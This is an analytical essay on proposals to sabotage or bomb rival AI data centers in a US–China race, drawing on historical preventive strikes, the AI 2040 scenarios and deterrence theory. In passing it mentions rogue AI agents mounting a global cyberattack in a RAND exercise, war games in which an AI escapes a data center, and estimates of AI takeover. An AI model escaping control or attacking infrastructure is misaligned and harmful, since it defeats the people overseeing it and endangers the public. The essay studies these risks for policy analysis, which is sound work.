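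The headlines grew less accurate over the following week. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), which carried the South China Morning Post's headline, was roughly right. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, described the strikes as a proposal rather than something to consider. By September 11, Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, had phrased the idea as an instruction. Some readers online found no mention of bombing in the report's summary and wrongly concluded that journalists had invented it.

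In May, Stokes and Remler (2026) also urged Washington to hold talks with China on military AI, partly because successful talks would lower the risk of a war between the two. Still, "when and how" is a loaded way to frame an exercise, because the players should also be free to conclude that no plausible evidence would justify a strike.

### The kind of breakthrough a strike would have to stop

Stokes worries that China could make a surprise technological breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, that would erase an American lead of some months. But Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. If China came first despite that, it would probably be because its researchers had found much better methods, which bombing data centers would do little to counter.

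A strike could still set China back, because even with better methods it would need chips to run its AI, and export controls would make lost chips hard to replace. But if the breakthrough was a method, the United States could close the gap at far less risk by stealing it. Stokes thinks China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify this "legally and normatively." He admits, though, that American intelligence hasn't been organized to steal technological secrets for decades. Building up that ability looks like a better use of the next two years than preparing strikes.

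Stokes describes what a "laggard state" could do to the leader, and for now the laggard is China. A Chinese planner could also apply his list of options to data centers in Indiana and Wisconsin.

### Reactions in Washington and China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, told the South China Morning Post that a strike could start "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers." He called attacking data centers because of how China might or might not use them later "the height of recklessness." This is the standard objection to preventive war, and Stokes concedes much of it, since he also says strikes could lead to general war. They disagree about whether the government should prepare the option at all.

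In 2023, before this dispute, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He wanted to enforce an international ban on large training runs, whoever broke it. Stokes considers strikes for national advantage, which China would find much harder to accept.

The fiercest reply came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the nationalist Chinese newspaper Global Times. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) says China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He says it should respond by hitting American bases and American-owned data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He suggests using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, at a few hundred million yuan each. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible,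 and Chinese think tanks to publish their own proposals in response to the CNAS report.

Hu says he aims to prevent a war by making Americans afraid to try. But the intercontinental missiles he has chosen are dangerous because, as the RAND researchers pointed out in their criticism of MAIM, a radar operator can't tell whether such a missile is carrying a nuclear warhead. An American president might have half an hour to decide whether the missiles coming toward the country were only a reply in kind.

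Hu wrote as a private citizen and noted that Chinese officials don't discuss such showdowns in public. Dong and Sun (2026), in *外交部：坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队*, reported that the Foreign Ministry objected to "bloc confrontation" over AI, but the ministry did so on August 19, eight days before Stokes's report came out, in answer to a question about American pressure on other countries to choose sides.

*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on the Canadian Chinese-language news site 华侨网, accepted that a think tank's report isn't a government decision but argued that openly discussing strikes still poisons the atmosphere. This argument has some merit, since eight days after publication a prominent Chinese commentator was calling for more nuclear weapons and attacks on the American mainland, although the US government had adopted none of Stokes's ideas.

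### The danger of not knowing

In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers the long uncertainty before AGI the greatest danger. Stokes's proposal to track AI progress better would reduce that uncertainty, but the proposal to prepare a strike plan would make each mistake more harmful, because a frightened president would have a strike ready to order.

If each year of uncertainty brings a 3% chance that one side misjudges the other and attacks, the chance of at least one attack is about 9% over three years and 26% over ten (1 − 0.97^10). A quick race would then be much safer, as Kreps argues. But a quick race may make leaders more nervous, and if the yearly risk in a three-year race rose above about 10%, it would be more dangerous than the ten-year race. Nobody knows these rates, so the example can't establish which race is safer. It does show that a strike plan that raises the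 yearly risk even slightly does more harm the longer the uncertainty lasts.

The exercise Stokes wants could follow the model of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes. The players act as the president's senior security officials. A simulated national security adviser leads them through an acute crisis, and they have to recommend a response.

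One of these crises, the "Robot Insurgency", is a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A strike on Chinese data centers might look sensible to someone who blamed Beijing. If a rogue AI was responsible, the same strike would be a disaster, because the American and Chinese governments would need each other's help to shut the AI down. The result is good evidence that attribution would dominate such a crisis. It is weaker evidence about escalation, because the players only recommended an American response and did not have to deal with China's reply.

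RAND researchers have also suggested an alternative to stopping a rival. Their Rideout strategy calls for protecting American AI from attack and developing ways to counter the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. This would take longer than a strike, but it wouldn't require anyone to know the moment China reached AGI.

### The strike on China that Washington rejected in 1964

The closest precedent also concerns China. In the early 1960s, American satellites and spy planes photographed what looked like a Chinese nuclear weapons program. President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb was probably the most serious problem facing the world. Mao had talked lightly of surviving a nuclear war, and Kennedy's officials feared that having the bomb would make him reckless.

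The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson have reconstructed the planning from declassified documents. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of options that included diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes and even a tactical nuclear weapon. In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September, Kennedy asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, whether planes could drop 300 to 500 commandos on a suspected nuclear plant at Baotou, in northern China.

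Kennedy died that November, and the planning continued under Lyndon Johnson. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed the main study arguing against an attack. He expected a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious, because its few weapons would be no match for America's thousands. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites. An attack would at best stop the program for perhaps four or five years, and the world would see the United States as the aggressor. Some officials disagreed, including George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who wrote a paper in favor of reconsidering an attack.

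On September 15, 1964, President Johnson and his top advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. Bundy recorded that "we would prefer to have a Chinese test take place" than to attack then. They kept the option open in case the United States and China went to war for some other reason. Ten days later, Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested one on October 16.

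Before the test, American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor they thought was at Baotou. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, and Baotou had no such reactor. A commando raid under Kennedy would have risked war to attack the wrong site. Analysts looking for the data center behind a Chinese breakthrough could easily make a similar mistake, because a training run is harder to identify from the air than a large uranium plant.

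The fears about Mao also proved exaggerated. China didn't deploy a missile that could reach the continental United States until about 1981. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it opposed the idea, and Nixon visited Beijing less than three years later. A strike in 1964 could well have prevented that improvement in relations.

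A supporter of striking data centers could reply that AGI might matter much more than China's first bomb. Robert Johnson's conclusion depended on his judgment that a few bombs wouldn't change the balance of power, whereas superintelligence could if Aschenbrenner is right. But officials in 1963 also believed they were facing something unprecedented, and China, which had no nuclear weapons to respond with then, now has several hundred.

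### Osirak and the program that grew afterward

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was due to start operating soon. They destroyed it in about two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the United States briefly held back deliveries of fighter jets. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, didn't retaliate militarily at the time. France never rebuilt the reactor.

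The delay is much harder to measure than the damage. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French staff and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option without a firm program. Afterward, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons program based on enriched uranium. According to figures cited by Dan Reiter, another political scientist, Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

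The secret program was also much harder to find. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20. Iraq by then was probably within a few years of a bomb, and only losing the war and undergoing years of inspections stopped it. Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam could have expelled the French and the inspectors, and that without the raid he might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait. This can't be proved or ruled out.

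The raid's effect on Iraq's motivation is a serious warning about striking a country that hasn't made AGI its priority. Suppose China is two years from AGI and a strike adds six months of work. If China then speeds up its research by more than a quarter, it will finish those 2.5 years of work in less than two years, sooner than it would have without the strike. If China is only three months from AGI and the strike adds the same six months, it would have to more than triple its pace to finish sooner. A late strike is therefore less likely to backfire in this way. But the attacker's spies would have to distinguish a project three months from AGI from one two years away, and by then China would have more reason to fight.

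The best example for the other side is Israel's September 2007 attack on Syria, which destroyed a nearly finished reactor that Syria had secretly built with North Korean help. Syria didn't retaliate or rebuild. Israel didn't admit to the raid for more than ten years, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to deny that there had been a reactor and avoid pressure to respond. But Syria had one reactor, foreign suppliers and little ability to start again, whereas China designs its own AI, has many data centers and couldn't easily deny an attack on one.

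### Iran since June 2025

Iran had spent years burying its most sensitive work to protect it from attack. On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites, and it killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. On June 22, American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and at Natanz, which Stuxnet had attacked, while cruise missiles hit Isfahan.

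Estimates of the delay varied widely. President Trump said the sites were obliterated. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which soon leaked, put the setback at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and enough for several bombs if enriched further. In response to the strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer check where the material was.

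Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel during the 12-day war and killed about 30 people. It responded to the United States with only 14 missiles, fired at an American air base in Qatar after enough warning that nobody died. A ceasefire followed the next day. Anyone who thinks China might absorb a strike can cite Iran's restraint toward the United States.

Iran held back after the American strike of June 2025, which its leaders could treat as a raid on three sites. The American and Israeli strikes of February 2026 had aims beyond the nuclear program and killed Iran's supreme leader, which left the government much less reason for restraint. Iran then attacked targets across the Gulf, including Amazon's data centers. Its response in each case depended on what its leaders thought the attackers were trying to do. American planners might also think of bombing a Chinese AI project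 as a limited raid. But if Chinese leaders believed that AGI would decide which country dominated the century, they would probably see it as something closer to the February 2026 attack.

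## AI 2040: sabotaging China or agreeing to keep data centers vulnerable

*AI 2040* also considers attacks on Chinese AI, as part of a plan it advises against. In its scenario, a new American president has to decide in 2029 what to do about companies that are close to automating AI research. One option, Plan B, is to slow China by force. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a verified deal with China that delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Under that deal, each country would build its new data centers so that the other could disable them.

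The AI Futures Project calls Plan A plausible enough to aim for, but doesn't expect it to happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that five AI 2040 authors gave separate estimates, ranging from 3–15% for Plan A, 8–15% for Plan B, and 25–50% for an unrestrained race, which all five consider the most likely path.

### Plan B

Plan B is a short sketch. In order, its main steps are:

1. Talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check whether Americans are complying.
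2. The president announces an American-led coalition. Countries that join and follow its rules get access to frontier AI, and the rest "will become our adversaries."
3. The government merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the major American AI companies into one project, which the president ultimately controls.
4. Other countries ask how they can verify what the project is doing. They get no satisfying answer, since Washington won't admit foreign inspectors.
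5. The two sides' rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage.
6. By 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating toward war.

Plan B ends before a war or a handover. In a discussion of the launch, an AI Futures Project author said that the short scenarios deliberately have ambiguous endings. Plan B therefore shows how sabotage could bring two countries to the edge of war, but doesn't predict whether they would fight.

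In Plan B, each country escalates because it fears that the other will reach superintelligence first. China has good reason for that fear, because a single secret US project under the president's control looks very much like the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage the country making such a bid, but in Plan B the United States both makes the bid and sabotages China.

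In a critique summarized by Hamamoto, the AI policy commentator Séb Krier argues that *AI 2040* gives Taiwan too little attention. This matters especially for Plan B. If American sabotage were crippling China's data centers, Beijing could retaliate by cutting off Taiwan's chip supply, which would hurt the American project without an attack on American soil.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how the plans would turn out if the United States began attempting them in early 2029. The second column of the table gives the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world.

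| Plan | Time available | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deal with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 without | 50% | 25% |
| C+: American regulation, no sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland's estimates give only weak support for sabotage, though he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. He estimates that, compared with a race, American regulation alone raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 20 percentage points. Adding sabotage raises it by only 5 more and doesn't improve the chance of a great future. Most of Plan B's benefit comes from American companies slowing down, which wouldn't require sabotage.

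AI 2040 expresses "complicated feelings" about Plan B. It says a well-run version might buy more time than regulation alone, but that the risk of war is high. It also expresses worry that a government would adopt the sabotage and skip the slowdown, because American companies would resist slowing down.

### The deal in Plan A

In *AI 2027* the leading country brushed off China's treaty offers. In Plan A the leading country makes the offer, and China accepts.

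The agreement's first-year rules are crude but easy to check. The owners of large data centers and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, starting with companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips. Each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training runs stop, though companies can still serve customers with existing models, and devices in the data centers confirm that nobody is training a new one. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute, and most other countries have joined.

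Research restarts in 2030, and AI companies have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the countries pause again to work on alignment. In 2040, they cautiously resume developing AI toward superintelligence.

The deal creates a new danger because the world keeps building data centers while it is in force. If the deal collapsed, companies could turn all the extra compute to AI research at once. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* attributes the term "dry tinder" for this compute to Tom Davidson, an AI strategy researcher. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away with the compute of 2033.

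In AI 2040, the reporting threshold of 0.001% of the world's compute equals about 2,800 H100-equivalents early in the deal, which implies a world total of about 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much, so over 99% of the compute would be newer than the deal.

### Data centers that a rival can shut down

AI 2040 proposes making the new data centers easy to destroy, so that if the agreement collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had before. It calls this "mutually assured compute destruction," and Kokotajlo suggests two ways to arrange it.

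The first is a kill switch. Chinese chips would need a regular code from the United States to keep working, and American chips would need one from China. Shutting down chips this way would be bloodless, but each government might suspect that the other had found a way around the switch.

The second method is harder to cheat. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and Chinese forces would move to seize the American ones. The staff at each site would presumably wreck their chips to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo would use both methods, since some politicians distrust clever hardware and others would hate to put American data centers in Mongolia.

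The aim is to let each side undo the other's gains without attacking its homeland. Kokotajlo says that if China had to fire missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, the attack could easily lead to a third world war. He wants destroying compute to be an "off-ramp" from such a war.

MAIM also relies on AI projects being vulnerable, but mostly as an accident of how companies build them, and a rival would exploit that vulnerability by hacking or bombing. In Plan A, governments would agree in advance on the vulnerability and how to use it. They would also already have inspectors in place, whereas MAIM's proponents hope to use the threat of sabotage to get inspectors in.

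### If one side breaks the deal

The response depends on how a country breaks the deal. In one case in the scenario, a Chinese company at a declared data center makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release, which could invalidate safety tests done beforehand. Foreign experts notice quickly because companies publish their research activity. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Neither country damages the other's data centers during the dispute.

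A second possibility is that one side stops being open, which could happen because of a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI. If China expels the inspectors, the United States can no longer tell whether China is racing to superintelligence, so it withholds its codes and moves against the Chinese sites in Canada. China responds in Mongolia. Both countries are left with their older data centers at home and everything their researchers have learned in the meantime. They might then start racing again, but much more slowly than if they had kept the new chips.

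The third possibility is a secret project, such as one the Chinese Communist Party builds under a hydroelectric dam with smuggled chips. An American kill switch wouldn't work on those chips, and seizing sites in Canada wouldn't stop the project. The main protection is that the project would be small. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports the team's calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project wins at under 10% in this scenario. A reader replied that China might cheat anyway, since the deal would slow America whether or not the secret project succeeded.

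Destroying the open data centers would help a cheater. If China had hidden 1% of the original 280 million H100-equivalents, those chips would make up less than 0.01% of the world's compute in 2034. If both sides then destroyed everything built since the deal, they would make up about 1% of what was left. That is still a small share, but a government with a secret project would lose less if the deal collapsed than its rival thought.

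### Whether a government would press the button

A government that destroyed its rival's compute would have to expect to lose its own. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, drew on Davidson's critique to raise the problem that China might therefore break the deal, believing the United States wouldn't wreck its own economy to punish it.

This problem gets worse over time. In the scenario, AIs and robots do about 20% of the world's work by economic value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. By then, destroying the new data centers would be like losing most of the workforce.

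Suppose a government thinks that losing this compute would be a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe. It would destroy the data centers only if it thought its rival's work had more than a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The rival could take five separate steps that each carried a 5% risk. No single step would justify destroying the data centers, but together the five would carry a risk of about 23%.

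Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He wants destruction to be so costly that nobody threatens it over a tariff. He also describes how the threat could fail. A new president who likes AI lets American companies start an intelligence explosion because safety research has made real but incomplete progress. Other countries are worried, but not enough to ruin their economies, so they let it happen and hope for the best. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem. That is a fair defense of the delay, but he is also conceding that the threat might not prevent the intelligence explosion.

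Davidson would instead limit the number of chips and let the software improve. If that deal broke down, the two countries would need years to build the data centers for a very fast intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant. He prefers Plan A because governments can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget better algorithms, and because extra compute would let companies use safer but less efficient methods. But Plan A depends on governments going through with destroying the chips, which Davidson's proposal doesn't require.

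### Seizure, false alarms and host countries

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that vulnerable data centers could make a crisis more dangerous. Each would be a valuable hostage within the rival's reach, which could tempt the rival to seize it and the owner to destroy it too soon.

Suppose American troops gather near a Chinese data center in Canada for what Washington calls an exercise. If the Chinese staff wait and the troops attack, the United States may capture the chips. The kill switch would not prevent their use, because the United States supplies the codes that keep those chips running. If the staff destroy the chips and the troops were only exercising, China has lost an enormous investment by mistake. Beijing might then attack the American sites in Mongolia, because China would be far behind the United States if those sites survived.

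The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the warning of a dangerous AI project would be a judgment by experts who often disagree, not a radar signal. Leaders might also use the button for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips. The post also objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, apart from two presidents bargaining and threatening each other.

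One of the scenario's authors replied to the post that even such a loosely structured deal would be better than the status quo, and invited readers to propose something better. Kokotajlo argues more broadly that destruction would be a last resort because it would do both sides so much harm. That should discourage a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't help staff who had an hour to decide whether an attack had begun. Friedman is right about sites in third countries. Kill switches would be safer in a false alarm if the chips could restart once the codes resumed, but a switch that did no lasting damage would also be more tempting to use in a trade dispute.

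Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Kokotajlo replies that if Canadians refuse, the two governments can find a country that is willing. Mongolia has no AI industry and might welcome one. In return for hosting the data centers, it could ask for part-ownership or the right to monitor them. It would also gain real power, since it could destroy the data centers itself. He admits that bargaining over who gets that power could make the deal fail.

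Money and influence might well persuade a government to host the data centers, but if the deal collapsed, Chinese troops would still have to enter Mongolia. The operation would be bloodless only if Mongolians and the American staff chose not to resist. Canada, as an American ally, would be expected to help the United States seize the data centers there. China would know this from the start, and might ask for a host less friendly to the United States.

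According to Friedman, AI 2040's own analysis puts the deal's chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, or roughly 6% a year. Alexander cites precedents from arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

### Diplomacy since the Beijing summit

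Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and Xi visited Washington in September. Plan A would go much further than discussion, putting Chinese inspectors in American data centers within a year. In late July, Kokotajlo still thought any major deal with China was unlikely. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections to enforce this.

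Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal if they conclude that they can't catch up. The forum poster doubts they will reach that conclusion, since China trails in AI by perhaps eight months but leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. The author who replied conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said it would strengthen the United States' reason. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

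A frightening incident could persuade both governments to stop racing. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, and in several of them leaders who had been racing suddenly agreed to shut AI down, though usually too late. These agreements often came after an AI had escaped from a data center.

The group has meanwhile turned to domestic policy, suggesting in August that the United States could regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. Kokotajlo argues that regulating American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much from them. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research. On September 30, Kokotajlo urged a Senate subcommittee to require more openness and to shift compute away from AI research.

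The technology for checking compliance with a deal isn't ready. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or isn't on track. Kokotajlo says governments could begin without the technology by sending people to confirm that the chips are switched off, but this would also cut off paying customers. He estimates that a crash program could have better equipment working in six to 18 months, and that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

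Smuggling could spoil a deal that both governments wanted. China may not know where all its smuggled chips are, so it couldn't prove to American inspectors that none were in a secret project. Kokotajlo wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, visits to declared civilian data centers and some relief from export controls in exchange for Chinese concessions.

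## Whether the threat of sabotage prevents a race or starts a war

Under Plan A, governments would agree in advance on how they could disable each other's data centers. The other forecasts and proposals have no such agreement, so the outcome depends heavily on how the victim of an attack responds.

| Case | Who sabotages whom | The lead | What the attacker can see | Does sabotage work? | How the victim responds |
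|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Mostly the United States, the leader, against China | A few months at most | Roughly who is ahead, and where China's main site is | Slows China by 25–40% | Hacks back, seeks a deal, threatens war |
| MAIM | Any threatened state, against a bid for dominance | Any lead that could become decisive | Enough to recognize the bid in time | Yes, before the bid succeeds | Gives up the bid, or never starts it |
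| *AI 2040*, Plan B | The United States and China, against each other | United States ahead | China can't inspect the American project | Buys roughly 6 to 18 months | Escalates from hacking to physical sabotage |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Either side, if the other breaks the deal | Not decisive while the deal holds | Nearly everything | Removes most compute built since the deal | Disables the attacker's new sites too |
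| Stokes's proposal | Possibly the United States, against China | China about to reach AGI first | Perhaps too little to know that AGI is near | Uncertain | Possibly general war |

*AI 2027* and MAIM share the premise that a state won't passively accept losing the race and, with it, its independence. In *AI 2027*, such a state looks for a deal, and if it can't get one, it must choose between war and effective surrender. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to sabotage the leader, and they expect the leader to foresee this and hold back.

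The outcomes differ because *AI 2027* and MAIM make different assumptions about sabotage and the leading country. MAIM works only if the trailing country can stop the leading country's project and the leading country expects an attack. In *AI 2027*, hacking slows a project but can't stop it, and the leading country has the better hackers, so the United States uses sabotage to protect its lead. In one ending, the American president also gambles that China won't fight.

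### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why they sometimes can't. One reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger. Fearon himself doubts that AI could quickly defeat a nuclear power.

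In a simple example of Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 point a year, and each values a point next year at 0.9 points today. The whole future is then worth 10 points, including 1 from this year. Whoever wins a war takes everything for good. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now and would lose 0.5 points by fighting, so war is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.5, or 4.5 points, to it.

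Next year the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 10%. A war would then be worth only 0.5 points to it, so the rising state could leave it 5% of the prize each year without provoking a fight. Even if the rising state gives it everything this year, peace is worth only 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45 points, so the declining state does better by attacking now. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 45%, peace would be worth 4.6 points and it would accept.

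The declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack by its rival. Both sides know the odds exactly, so better intelligence wouldn't help. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies pre-emptive attacks. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that the danger doesn't originate with MAIM.

In Fearon's example from 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have pushed anyway and Austria would have had to give in.

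The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to superintelligence. It gives a more than 50% chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country that breaks a treaty can normally expect to lose trade and allies, but other countries couldn't punish one that had a decisive advantage. One remedy the post suggests is an AI that refuses to help its own government disempower other countries. Rivals would have to verify that the AI would refuse and that the government hadn't kept a more obedient copy.

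A rising state can also avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Under the European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Plan A's destructible data centers would serve a similar purpose.

In Fearon's model the shift in power happens on its own, whereas a government chooses whether to bid for superintelligence. That makes peace easier if rivals can see the choice. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that shift the balance of power by investing in their armed forces. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and nobody fights. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to arm in secret so that its rival finds out too late to stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

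This is probably the existing theory closest to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the peaceful case, in which rivals can see what the others are doing. But AI projects are currently hard to assess from outside, so the case with hidden investment fits them better.

*Hedging for Better Bets* is more hopeful. It models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment gives the rising state less to gain from faking friendliness, so its friendly behavior becomes more believable, and the declining state can avoid war even if power shifts a long way. Mild sabotage might serve this purpose for China. But the model still predicts preventive war when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible, and the General Secretary in *AI 2027* is close to that point.

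### The fear of an attack and the risks of a long campaign

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side could grow more and more likely to attack because the other was afraid. He compared the problem to a homeowner with a gun finding an armed burglar downstairs, when neither wants to shoot but each might because the other might.

Between two calculating players who know the odds, this fear doesn't build up gradually. In an example from the book version, Schelling (1980) assigns 1 point to peace, 0.5 to a successful surprise attack and −0.5 to being the victim of one. If both sides attack at once, each gets 0. Suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking through madness or by mistake. Waiting is then worth 0.64 points and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If that chance exceeds 50% for either side, both attack.

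An imperfect warning system can produce the spiral. A government that grows more worried will act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and will also act on weaker evidence. Intelligence about a rival's AI is a very imperfect warning system, so Schelling's result is a serious concern for MAIM.

The spiral also requires a large advantage in striking first. Attacking a data center protects the attacker less than a nuclear first strike might, because the victim can still hit back. That would change if the AI in the data center did most of the victim's hacking, because destroying the data center could then prevent a counterattack.

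Schelling also distinguishes deterring an opponent from compelling one. A driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide. It is harder to make someone already in the road move, and doing so often means starting something painful and continuing until they comply. MAIM is supposed to deter, but if companies automate their research gradually, a rival might notice only once the work is well under way and would then have to compel them to stop.

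That could mean months of sabotage, with a risk of war that neither government fully controlled. Schelling thought a threat like this could work if the risk was moderate and the other side could comply quickly. A 1% risk of war each week would add up to about 23% over six months (1 − 0.99^26).

Nuclear weapons may encourage such campaigns, because governments that feel sure nobody will start a nuclear war may feel freer to attack each other in smaller ways. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Arms Control Wonk (2010) quotes the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who noted in 1965 that greater stability in the nuclear balance might mean less stability at lower levels of violence.

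*Revisiting Strategic Stability*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reports that many observers see the stability-instability paradox in rivalries such as the one between the United States and China, or expect it there, and worry that a smaller confrontation could turn nuclear. The paradox makes the threat of cyber sabotage more credible, but also makes sabotage more likely.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

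A simple model brings these arguments together. Call the country that is ahead the leader and the other one the follower. The follower attacks if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *w* × *W*

The left side is the earlier test of whether a strike looks worthwhile, with *p* now the chance that the leader would otherwise win the race. The right side splits the expected harm into the direct harm from attacking, *c*, and the harm from a war, *W*, multiplied by the chance that the attack starts one, *w*. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

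Suppose the attack has a 60% chance of working, the leader has a 50% chance of winning, and the follower would lose 100 points if it lost the race. The expected gain from attacking is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100, or 30 points. If the direct loss from attacking is 2 points and there is a 10% chance of a war that would lose the follower 200, the expected loss is 2 + 0.1 × 200, or 22 points, and the follower attacks. If the chance of war is 20%, the expected loss is 42 points and the follower doesn't attack. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of war is 14%.

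The stability–instability paradox applies here through *w*, the chance of war. A follower will attack if it trusts nuclear weapons to keep *w* below 14%. Barnett and Scher ask how a country could show that its strikes would hit data centers and not cities. Showing this would make each attack less dangerous, but it would also make more attacks look worthwhile.

The formula counts only the extra risk of war that the attack creates. If Chinese leaders thought war was 20% likely anyway, and that an attack would raise the chance to 30%, they would count only the additional 10 percentage points. Leaders are therefore more likely to start a war if they already expect one.

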